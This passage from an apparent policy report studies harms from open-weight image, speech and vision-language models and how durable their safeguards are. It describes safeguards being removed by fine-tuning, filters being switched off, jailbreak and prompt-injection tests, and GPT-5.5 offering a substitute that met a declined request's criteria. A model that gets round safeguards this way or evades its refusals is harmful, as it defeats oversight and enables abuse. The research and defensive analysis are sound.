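One remedy is for the law to cap the total increase since a fixed date. With a cap of 50%, the first four releases would pass, because 1.1⁴ is about 1.46, and the fifth would fail, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. But the fifth developer could fairly complain that its model is no more harmful than the first developer's. And if the sixth developer is in a country without such a law, the total will rise anyway. Developers could instead publish comparisons of their model with both the models available now and those available on the fixed date. This would show the total increase without requiring anyone to decide which developer to stop.

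The example also assumes that every release adds as much as the one before, but later models may add less because they overlap with earlier ones. If the first adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, ten releases increase the total by only about 21%, and nearly all of that comes from the first few. The "already available" objection would then be largely correct for later models.

Real releases probably don't fit either pattern exactly. Many similar models might add very little abuse until one produces much more realistic output or is much easier to adapt. The first Flux models, released two years after Stable Diffusion, may have been an example. A rule that exempted new models because unsafe ones already existed would have exempted Flux too.

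## How the risks differ for voice cloning and for models that read images

The evidence from Flux, Wan 2.x and Grok concerns pictures that do harm because of what they show. A tester can look at such a picture and decide whether the model should have made it. But a scammer can use a cloned voice to defraud someone with a sentence as ordinary as "I've changed my phone number", and a vision-language model can help a stalker by naming a street. Neither output looks like prohibited content. The victims and the other tools available to misusers also differ, so a standard written for image generators would miss most of the risk from speech and vision-language models.

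### Three seconds of speech

People who want an image model to depict a particular person often train an adapter first. Current speech models can imitate someone with no training at all. In the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes open-weight models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The largest has 1.7 billion weights, and the licence, Apache 2.0, permits any use. Cloning takes three steps:

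1. A speaker encoder, a small network, converts the recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice.
2. A language model takes this list and the new text, and predicts a series of codes that each represent a fraction of a second of sound.
3. A decoder turns the codes into audio.

If the user also supplies a transcript of the recording, the model continues in the same voice and better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. In the Qwen team's own set-up, a smaller version produced its first sound after 97 milliseconds, fast enough for a live phone call.

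Civitai could ban adapters that reproduce real people because each one is a separate file with a person's name on it. Voice cloning leaves no such file, so a platform would have to ban the speech model itself.

Researchers measure how closely a clone matches its target with a separate network that turns each recording into a list of numbers. If *a* is the list for the real voice and *b* the list for the clone, then

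similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. The Qwen team reports that its model scored higher on similarity than commercial services from ElevenLabs and MiniMax in all ten languages it tested. Newer models score higher. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.753 for its own model on a standard English test, compared with 0.714 for Qwen3-TTS.

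Developers publish these scores as a measure of quality, but the scores also measure how well a model can impersonate someone. This makes a threshold much harder to design for voice cloning than for sexual images. An image generator is still useful if its developer suppresses nudity, but a voice cloner has to sound like the person to be useful.

A developer could leave cloning out and offer only preset voices, but other people may be able to add it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that generates video and sound but doesn't let the user control whose voice is heard. The researchers added one layer of weights and fine-tuned the model for a fairly short time. In a test with 30 speakers, it then matched their voices more closely than five specialised voice-cloning models did. An input-output evaluation of the original model would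 have found no cloning ability. Most fraudsters could not make these changes themselves, but they would only need one skilled person to publish the modified model.

### What loss figures and listening tests show

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of that.

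Only a small part of the total clearly involves cloned voices. Investment scams account for 71% of the total, and many of those use AI to write messages. The FBI ties only one figure closely to voice cloning, the losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, less than 1% of the AI total. Fraudsters also use cloned voices to request payments from businesses. AI-related losses from that kind of fraud were $30 million, but the FBI does not separate calls from emails.

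The true losses could be much higher, because victims who never realise that a voice was fake won't mention AI, though others may mistake a good human impression for AI. The FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

Listening tests give better evidence that clones can deceive people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median participant said yes for 83% of the pairs made up of a real speaker and that speaker's clone. The figure was 11% for pairs of different people with similar voices, so participants were not just saying yes to everything.

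Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 people to rate 40 human voices and a clone of each, and found that clones can sound as real as human recordings. The participants were listening to strangers, though, and a parent might notice a flaw in a clone of their own child. But a frightened parent on a bad phone line might notice less than a volunteer in a quiet room.

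We don't know how much of this fraud depends on open-weight models, and the FBI does not report which tools the offenders used. Lavan and colleagues made their clones in 2024 with ElevenLabs' commercial service, using about four minutes of speech per person. Open models now need far less audio and get higher similarity scores, but those scores are calculated by software, and human listeners might judge the similarity differently.

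The argument that open weights add to the risk is therefore mostly inference. A commercial service could help the police identify a customer, but nobody has records of who uses a speech model that runs at home. This difference matters less if fraudsters can easily find a commercial service that checks very little. Police forces could help settle the question by recording which tool was used in cases where they seize a suspect's computer.

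### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft tried to withdraw an open speech model in 2025. On 25 August it published VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and can clone voices from recordings. According to the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft removed the speech-generation code on 5 September after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not specify what those uses were.

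In the first version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". A developer could hardly ever meet that condition for an open-weight model, and the later version leaves it out.

Microsoft also withdrew the larger of its two VibeVoice models, but volunteers had already copied it. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page offers the model from a copy uploaded on 4 September, together with the deleted code. vibevoice-community (2025), which maintains its own version, dates Microsoft's first removal to that day. The group restored the code and added tools for fine-tuning. cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF* provides compressed copies that run on smaller computers, and people downloaded them 1,890 times in one month. All this was probably lawful because Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone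 redistribute it.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. In 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed the smaller model, which the community's code can use to clone voices.

Microsoft's original documentation, which AEmotion Studio reproduces, mentions an audible statement that the speech is AI-generated, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. AEmotion Studio writes that all three are part of the weights and survive in its copy. This cannot be true of the log, because someone who runs the model offline sends no requests to Microsoft.

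In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model with a fixed set of voices. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it withheld the component that turns a new recording into a voice the model can use. Microsoft could presumably have done the same in August, and a review before release might have led it to do so when withholding the component could still prevent some misuse.

Fraudsters would probably have lost little, though. Guan and colleagues compare their own system with the smaller VibeVoice model and 16 other systems. VibeVoice has an English similarity score of 0.689, and ten of the 16 score higher, including one with about a fifteenth as many weights. Some of these came out after VibeVoice, but good cloning models already existed. VibeVoice stood out for making long recordings, which a short fraudulent phone call doesn't need.

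### Advice from a photograph of an experiment

Vision-language models can use a photo of a failed experiment to suggest what went wrong. This worries biologists because much laboratory skill never appears in textbooks. An experienced virologist may recognise a contaminated cell culture at a glance, while a beginner might waste weeks on it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this kind of practical knowledge. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing them in tissue and fixing failed experiments. SecureBio focused on methods that both legitimate researchers and weapon-makers could use, and left out overtly hazardous material.

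For comparison, SecureBio gives the questions to human specialists, who often answer only some of them. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every specialist who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done this. The GPT-5.5 version ran without OpenAI's filter for biological content and refused none of the questions. These conditions are similar to running an open-weight model with its safety filter switched off by the user.

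Both of these models are closed, and it is less clear how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch AI's test with photographs of furniture assembly put them about seven months behind. If the same gap held for virology, open-weight models would have reached GPT-5.5's score around November 2026. But performance on furniture assembly is a poor predictor of performance on virology, and developers could widen the gap by filtering biology papers out of the training data.

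A high score also doesn't prove that a beginner could make a dangerous virus with the model's help. The questions test the model's advice, and a beginner would still need equipment, materials and practice. The danger also extends beyond images, since the same version of GPT-5.5 scored 65% on SecureBio's text-only test about especially dangerous human pathogens. Testing vision-language models only on pictures would therefore miss much of the risk. A rule for all capable general-purpose models would cover the risks from both text and images.

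### Finding out where someone is

A vision-language model can also use the buildings, plants, road markings and signs in a photograph to estimate where it was taken. Journalists use this method to check whether a picture comes from a war zone. A stalker could use it to find someone who has moved to escape them.

Testing whether a model can locate a photograph is much easier than testing whether one can make CSAM, because location tests are lawful and have correct answers. A tester collects photographs that have never appeared online, removes any location data from the files, asks the model for coordinates and measures their distance from the true location. Researchers commonly report the share of answers within 1 kilometre, roughly the right street, and within 25 kilometres, roughly the right city.

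The choice of distance matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that two models both have a median error of 100 kilometres, but one places 2% of photographs within a kilometre and the other places 20%. The second model would be far more useful to a stalker.

Stalkers have other tools, including reverse image search and online groups of hobbyists skilled at locating photographs. An open-weight model would let them search faster and in private. A hobbyist might ask why someone wants to find a particular house, and a company could refuse the request or notice that one customer keeps uploading pictures of the same person. Nobody can make these checks when the model runs on the stalker's own computer. A limit on accuracy would also affect journalists, so a duty to publish evaluation results seems easier to justify.

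### Scores that measure refusals

Most safety comparisons of vision-language models measure how often a model gives a safe response, which depends heavily on whether it refuses harmful requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) is one such comparison and includes Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for four models. "Under attack" means that the testers used known tricks to get around safeguards.

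| Model | Images and text, ordinary tests | Images and text, under attack | Text only, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 92.1% | 97.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight) | 83.3% | 78.9% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 82.5% | 75.4% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 68.0% | 68.3% | 46.4% |

A fifth model, ByteDance's closed Doubao 1.8, had the lowest image-and-text score under attack, at 58.7%, so Qwen3-VL came second of five. This is some evidence that an open-weight model can be released with safeguards as good as those of most closed rivals.

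Ma and colleagues write that all the models became substantially less safe under attack. This is true of the text results, but with images, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher under attack than in the ordinary tests. The image attacks may have been weaker. If a legislator had required a score of 75% on the image tests, Qwen3-VL would have passed, even though text attacks produced unsafe responses from it about two times in three.

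The researchers' use of Qwen models in the ordinary text tests could also have helped or hurt Qwen3-VL's ranking. They used one to discard easy prompts from three of the five question sets and another to judge most of the answers.

A larger problem is that refusals are less informative for open-weight models. GPT-5.2's score reflects how it will behave for customers, but Qwen3-VL's holds only until somebody fine-tunes the model to stop refusing. Even a genuine refusal can be misleading, since in SecureBio's protein-design tasks GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. Tests of what a model knows and can do, such as the virology test, are therefore a better guide to the danger of open-weight models than a count of refusals.

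### What the developers of Apertus 1.5 tested

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a recent open release with both kinds of test. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre led its development. Its two models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, take text, images and audio as input and answer in text. They cannot produce fake pictures or clone a voice, so most of the tests for image generators and speech models would not apply to them.

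The team ran standard safety benchmarks and also checked whether the models refused harmless requests. Before release, it tested nine areas by hand:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- dual use and insurgency
- information operations, meaning organised propaganda
- sexual abuse, including of children
- offensive cybersecurity
- prompt injection through images or audio, where someone hides instructions for the model in a file
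- harmful disinformation
- harmful health advice
- defamation of private individuals

This is a broad list for a public project, and it weakens the claim that only large companies can afford to test before release. But the account of the manual tests is only about three pages long, and prompt injection is the only area defined by the models' new ability to process images and audio. None of the nine areas specifically covers locating people from photographs or testing versions fine-tuned for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The testers may have touched on these under another heading.

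Xu and colleagues also published earlier versions of the models, including base versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or the project's charter of values. Someone who wants a model without those values can start from a base version instead of removing the values from the final version. Users must accept a policy before they download any version, which lets the team contact them about updates. A standard that covered only the final version would leave out some of the files the developers released.

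### Harms and tests by modality

A minimum standard would need a different test for each kind of harm. The evidence that open weights increase harm is much stronger for sexual images than for fraud or stalking.

| Type of model | Main harm | Evidence that open weights add to it | Available test | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | NCII and CSAM | Strong for open models as a group, weaker for any single release | Hostile prompts with human judges, as for FLUX.2 | Results after fine-tuning or with adapters |
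| Video generators | NCII and CSAM | Moderate: adult-content users favour certain open models, but most of the content may be lawful | The same method, which few developers report using | Published results of any kind |
| Speech models | Fraud and impersonation | Weak: open models clone voices well, but loss figures don't identify the tools | Similarity scores and listening tests | A way to separate abusive cloning from lawful cloning |
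| Vision-language models, laboratory work | Help with biological weapons | Indirect: open models tend to follow closed ones after some months | Virology Capabilities Test | Whether a high score means real help for a beginner |
| Vision-language models, location | Stalking | Inferred from the lack of refusals and records | Photographs with known coordinates | What level of accuracy is dangerous |

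## Whether safeguards survive once anyone can modify the model

Developers of image generators rarely publish tests of whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Academic researchers have begun to run such tests, mostly on older versions of Stable Diffusion. They often measure how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. In each step, the program compares the model's output with a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

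Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. People disagree about how difficult it is today and whom that stops. As a rough rule, safeguards are harder to remove the earlier they enter a model's development, which starts with choosing the training data and ends with adding filters.

### Filters and other additions at run time

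*HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, notes that users can often get past Stable Diffusion's safety filters by rewording a prompt. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the filters off without any fine-tuning.

A newer kind of safeguard works inside the network while it generates, but has the same weakness. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, developed one for video generators and tested it on nine models. They first have a model generate a set of videos, label each as safe or unsafe with a classifier, and look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. When someone later uses the model, the software pushes those numbers towards the safe side:

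*h′* = *h* + *λ* · *δ*

Here *h* is the network's internal state roughly halfway through its layers, *δ* is the direction from unsafe to safe, and *λ* sets how strongly the method pushes *h* in that direction. The model then tends to produce a harmless video on a related subject. Kundu and colleagues report that the method also works against prompts designed to get around safeguards. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Kundu and colleagues write that most open-weight video models lack any built-in safety mechanism.

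Removable safeguards are still useful because websites that run an open model for the public can keep them on, and because they spare ordinary users unwanted nude images. Black Forest Labs found that moderation could catch nearly all of FLUX.2's remaining failures, which is relevant to such websites but not to an offender who works offline.

### Refusals and erased concepts

Refusal training can teach text and vision-language models to decline harmful requests. Image generators don't answer in words, so the nearest equivalent is concept erasure. Casper and colleagues find that fine-tuning intended to remove either kind of safeguard has consistently done so within dozens of steps.

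A recent erasure method helps to explain why. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, the part that converts a prompt into numbers. The training uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without nudity. A second network learns to tell the encoded versions apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The part of the model that draws the picture then receives nearly the same numbers in both cases and draws the harmless scene. The training takes seconds, and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 the method withstood hostile prompts better than those it was compared with.

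Farashah and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the erased concept can appear:

risk on unwanted prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + ½ *d*

"Risk" is the chance that a picture shows the erased concept. The number *d*, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how well the best available classifier can tell the two groups of encoded prompts apart. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and *d* is 0.1, unwanted prompts of the kind the proof covers produce it at most 6% of the time.

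But both terms on the right describe the model as its developer released it. Fine-tuning the encoder can raise *d*, and fine-tuning the rest of the model can raise the risk on harmless prompts. The method doesn't change the part of the model that draws the picture, so that part can still draw nudity.

Even before anyone modifies the model, erasure can also look more complete than it is. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore tests erasure methods on 200 prompts, once with one fixed noise pattern per prompt and once with 20 random ones. Using 20 patterns makes a large difference when failures are rare. If a prompt produces nudity on 2% of attempts, a single try will probably miss it, but 20 tries have a 33% chance of finding it.

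Fine-tuning is much more damaging to safeguards. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Stable Diffusion from which an established method had erased Van Gogh's style. After about 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model could paint in that style again. The paper concluded that, for an attacker, the erased model was essentially no harder to fine-tune than the original.

Someone who fine-tunes a model may weaken its safeguards without intending to. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed with two versions of Stable Diffusion that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures can bring back an erased concept. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports the same problem with harmless training data and warns that many users don't know about it. A hobbyist who teaches a model to draw a pet could weaken its safeguards, upload the result and pass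 the problem on to everyone who downloads it.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training tries to make an unwanted ability hard to relearn as well as hard to use. Abdalla and colleagues' method, GIFT, alternates between two exercises. One is ordinary training on harmless pictures, which preserves the model's quality. The other changes part of the network to reduce this quantity, which they call the immunisation loss:

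*L* = *L*_max + *β* · *L*_noise

*L*_max falls as the model gets worse at unwanted pictures. *L*_noise falls as the network's internal response to those pictures comes to resemble random noise, and *β* sets the balance between the two. The second term is included because a model can perform badly on a subject yet retain information about it that fine-tuning can recover.

Abdalla and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using one set of pictures to build the defence and another to attack it. Plain erasure lasted about 100 steps, while GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy the pictures used in the attack but still struggled to apply the style to a new subject. Other artists' styles followed the same overall trend. An earlier method blocked relearning more completely, but it damaged unrelated pictures and made the model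 harder to fine-tune for harmless purposes. Kamachee and colleagues report that GIFT resisted up to 2,500 steps on sexual content.

Those are the designers' own results, and defences usually look weaker when other people attack them. Casper and colleagues write that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas the best defences that other researchers have tested hold for only several hundred steps. Part of this difference may be due to the units, since each step can use many examples. For instance, 300 steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. But Casper and colleagues also found that longer-lasting defences tend to remove much of a model's general knowledge and fluency. Most of this research is on text models, so the figures may not apply exactly to image or video models.

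Designers also tend to train against a narrow range of attacks. A model that resists one kind of fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to another kind, or to other changes, such as being merged with a second model.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) explicitly aims to make erased content slow to recover. It tests this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by trying to restore the content with the original model as a guide. The test is demanding but slightly odd, since an attacker who already has the original would have little reason to repair the safer copy. The attacker would have more reason if the safer model were also the better one, which is the situation a developer of a new model would face.

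Even a defence that lasted much longer might not take an attacker much time or money to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether collecting suitable training examples would be a more serious obstacle. For synthetic NCII it probably wouldn't be, because pornography is easy to find.

Few developers seem to use these methods. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared eight large AI developers in late 2025. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in those releases. Özcan and colleagues, who want developers to invest in such safeguards, call them promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". A law that required them now would take effect while specialists are still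 learning how to build them.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Training-data filtering ought to be the safeguard that lasts longest. If a model never learned to produce something, someone who wants to misuse it has to teach it that ability from scratch instead of recovering one it already has.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering an entire field of science out of a text model's training data can give durable protection, while filtering out narrow scientific topics or simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. A filter that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also does little against a user who supplies the missing information. One text model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answers.

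Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question even the best results. They re-examined two text models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model had seemed slower to relearn what was missing. They found that this advantage could vanish or even reverse after a change to how the weights are expressed, which takes little compute and left both models' answers the same.

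Rosati and colleagues argue mathematically that two models can behave identically and contain the same information, yet learn at very different speeds when trained further. They construct an artificial model that contains no information about the forbidden subject and still learns it in a single step. Their work shows that a developer can't promise a model will be slow to learn material merely because it was absent from the training data. It doesn't show that filtering never helps, since they ran only a few trials on one pair of models.

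Nudity is probably closer to toxicity than to virology in this respect, because an image generator that can already draw people, skin and light has little more to learn to produce it. Two studies of image models test this more directly, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and apparently reversed that decision for SDXL, which created something like a natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai. The last column below is estimated from their figures.

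| Version | Adult pictures in training data | Adult-tagged variants | Adult variants per other variant | Other variants, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Mostly removed | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The filtered model, 2.x, has about 200 times fewer adult variants than 1.x. The difference is even larger for adult pictures, with searches returning 128 results for 2.x and at least 179,345 for 1.x.

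However, 2.x also has about 80 times fewer variants of every other kind. The 200-fold gap in adult variants is roughly 80 × 2.5. The factor of 80 comes from the model's general unpopularity, and the factor of 2.5 comes from a smaller share of adult content among its variants. If people had modified 2.x as often as 1.x and its mix of variants had stayed the same, it would have had about 15,000 adult variants instead of 186.

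Filtering may have caused some of 2.0's unpopularity, since it gave people who wanted nudity a reason to leave. But users also complained that 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles, and the model had a different text encoder. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed. The comparison is good evidence that filtering can accompany much less adult use of a particular model, but it can't show how much of the drop the filtering caused.

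It also doesn't show that total abuse fell. When 2.0 came out, people could keep using 1.x, and many evidently did, which was easier than repairing the new model. If every capable model had been filtered, some of these users would have had a much stronger reason to fine-tune one, and the 186 adult variants suggest that this was possible.

### A lawful substitute for an illegal test

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a recommendation by Thorn and All Tech Is Human that developers keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Removing known CSAM is not enough, because an image model that has separately learned what children look like and what sexual images look like may be able to combine the two.

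The researchers could not lawfully or ethically generate CSAM, so they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, in which the glasses stand in for the sexual content. If a model trained on few or no images of children can still generate a child with glasses, it might also be able to generate the illegal combination.

They first compared more than 20 automated methods for finding the pictures of children. The best method found 94% of these pictures. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the 6% it missed would amount to millions. It also flagged 35% of the pictures of people that contained no child, so a developer who used it would lose a lot of harmless material.

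Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures. They trained each model twice, with and without filtering, and kept everything else as similar as they could. People recruited online judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made this only slightly harder. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needed 12 tries with the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 with the one trained on the larger dataset. An automated search for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

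The researchers next fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. After that, the model trained on the larger dataset needed no more tries than its unfiltered version, and the model trained on the smaller dataset needed one more. When they instead taught the models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models.

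Better filtering of training data might not stop people from adding unwanted concepts through fine-tuning. To imitate perfect filtering, researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release, so it could not have been in the training data. They could not get a picture of the character by prompting. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. A cartoon character is a simple subject, but the result shows that people can add a concept missing from a model's training data and combine it with one the model has already learned.

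Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones, though "none" slightly overstates their results. The children in successful pictures looked about seven and a half years old on average with the unfiltered models, about 15 with the filtered models, and 10 or 11 after the filtered models were fine-tuned. Some offenders would care about this difference, but more fine-tuning might have removed it, and the researchers expect larger models to be easier to misuse.

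The proxy is also limited because CSAM is more complex than an image of a child wearing glasses, who usually has a visible face and clothes. The illegal combination might be harder or easier for real image models to produce, and in most places nobody can lawfully test this.

Filtering images of children out of the training data also affected lawful pictures. Models trained on the filtered data drew older-looking mothers, and one had more trouble drawing playgrounds. Users who have nothing to do with the misuse, such as children's book illustrators, would notice these changes.

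### Why the two findings are compatible

The Stable Diffusion figures show what a community of users did when it had a choice of models, whereas Creţu and colleagues measured what one skilled person could do with a single model. A filter that fails completely against a skilled person can still affect the community, because most people will not spend an afternoon on fine-tuning if another model already does what they want.

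Stability AI filtered out adult content and kept images of children, whereas Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children and assumed that adult content would remain. Stability AI's approach should do more against NCII, whose victims are mostly adults. Either approach might make CSAM harder to produce, but the two would limit lawful users in different ways.

Kamachee and colleagues cite the child-filtering experiment and accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to produce sexual content, but they conclude that filtering still makes misuse substantially harder. They disagree with Creţu and colleagues less about the evidence than about which misusers matter. Someone worried about teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates will value filtering because it stops most casual users, while someone worried about organised child abusers will see little value in it because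 it takes only 16 minutes to undo.

### How many tries success takes

Creţu and colleagues' counts come from a general formula. Let *r* be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so a person who wants to succeed at least once with probability *a* needs the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* ≥ *a*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *r*)

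Suppose a safeguard cuts the success rate *r* from 0.10 to 0.01. At *a* = 0.95, the number of tries rises from 29 to 299. When *r* is small, this number is about 3/*r*, so each tenfold cut in *r* means about ten times as many tries.

The same formula can be used to calculate the success rate per attempt. If twelve attempts give a 95% chance of producing the unwanted combination at least once, the filtered model was still producing it in about 22% of attempts, so it was far from having lost the ability.

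A safeguard that cut successes by 90% might make little difference on a home computer, even if it would look impressive in a developer's report. FLUX 3 Image Klein takes about nine seconds per picture on a mid-range card, so needing 299 pictures instead of 29 would increase the time from about four minutes to about 45, and the computer can run unattended. If the safeguard cut *r* to 0.0001, the person would need almost 30,000 pictures, which would take about three days.

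The calculation assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but some prompts work much better than others. Someone who finds a good one can reuse or share it, so the second success may take far fewer tries than the first. An average success rate can therefore understate the risk when people share prompts.

### Whether extra tries deter anyone

Needing more tries is a much greater deterrent on a closed service, because each try gives the company another chance to notice. In an invented example, a company detects 2% of abusive attempts and closes the account each time. A user who needs 29 tries has a 56% chance of getting through them undetected, while one who needs 299 has a chance of about 0.2%. On a home computer nobody is watching, so extra tries take only time and electricity.

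Creţu and colleagues express the total effort as

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *n*

where *t*₁ is the time needed to modify the model and *t*₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture. A model counts as secure if the total is longer than the developer thinks any attacker would accept, for which they suggest 20 years as an example. With an open-weight model, they argue, developers should concentrate on *t*₁ and try to make modification about as expensive as training a new model. A large *n* is little help if the attacker can reduce it again by fine-tuning for 16 minutes.

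Current defences are far from that goal. GIFT held back Van Gogh's style for 600 steps of fine-tuning, which would take about two minutes at the pace of Creţu and colleagues' run of several thousand steps. Speeds vary between models and methods, but not plausibly by enough to turn minutes into years.

They also doubt that delay would stop people who seek CSAM. These offenders already break the law, use sophisticated tools and may pool their resources. Even several days of generation might seem less risky to them than obtaining photographs of real abuse. The experiment did not test offenders' motives, but this judgment seems reasonable for the most committed.

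For casual users, the main obstacle is probably having to modify a model at all. A teenager may be willing to press a button 299 times but not know how to fine-tune a model. This makes filtering look more useful than the tries formula implies, but only until someone else uploads a version with the filtered capability restored or builds a nudification app on it. After that, *t*₁ for everyone else is the time it takes to download a file or open a website. The protection filtering gives therefore depends partly on whether distribution platforms host those versions.

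## Whether a test before release can measure the real risk

A testing requirement is useful only if the tests can distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. The developer of a closed model can test roughly what its customers will use, but the developer of an open-weight model has to predict how other people will modify it, and most of those modified versions don't exist on release day.

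### What a test of the released model leaves out

An input-output evaluation covers one version of the model, the file the developer plans to publish. A tampering evaluation adds some modified versions. If *h* is the harm a version can do, measured for example by how often it produces NCII, then

*h*(released version) ≤ highest *h* among the versions tested ≤ highest *h* among all versions a misuser could make

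Strictly, tampering evaluations give a lower bound on the worst a model could do, not the upper bound that Tse and colleagues describe, because a misuser may find an attack that the testers missed. But this bound is usually much closer to the worst case than one from tests without tampering.

A test before release can greatly understate a model's real risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found this when they tested OpenAI's gpt-oss for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model scored higher than the estimate for human experts, which was about 20%.

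Image generators raise the same difficulty. If a model returns a clothed figure when someone asks for a nude one, a tester can't tell from the picture whether the model is unable to draw nudity or whether concept erasure has hidden an ability that 100 steps of fine-tuning would bring back.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of text models, on 5 August 2025. Its tests of the larger model remain the most fully documented pre-release tampering evaluation of an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

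OpenAI fine-tuned the model in two ways. The first removed its refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities stayed about the same. The second was meant to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

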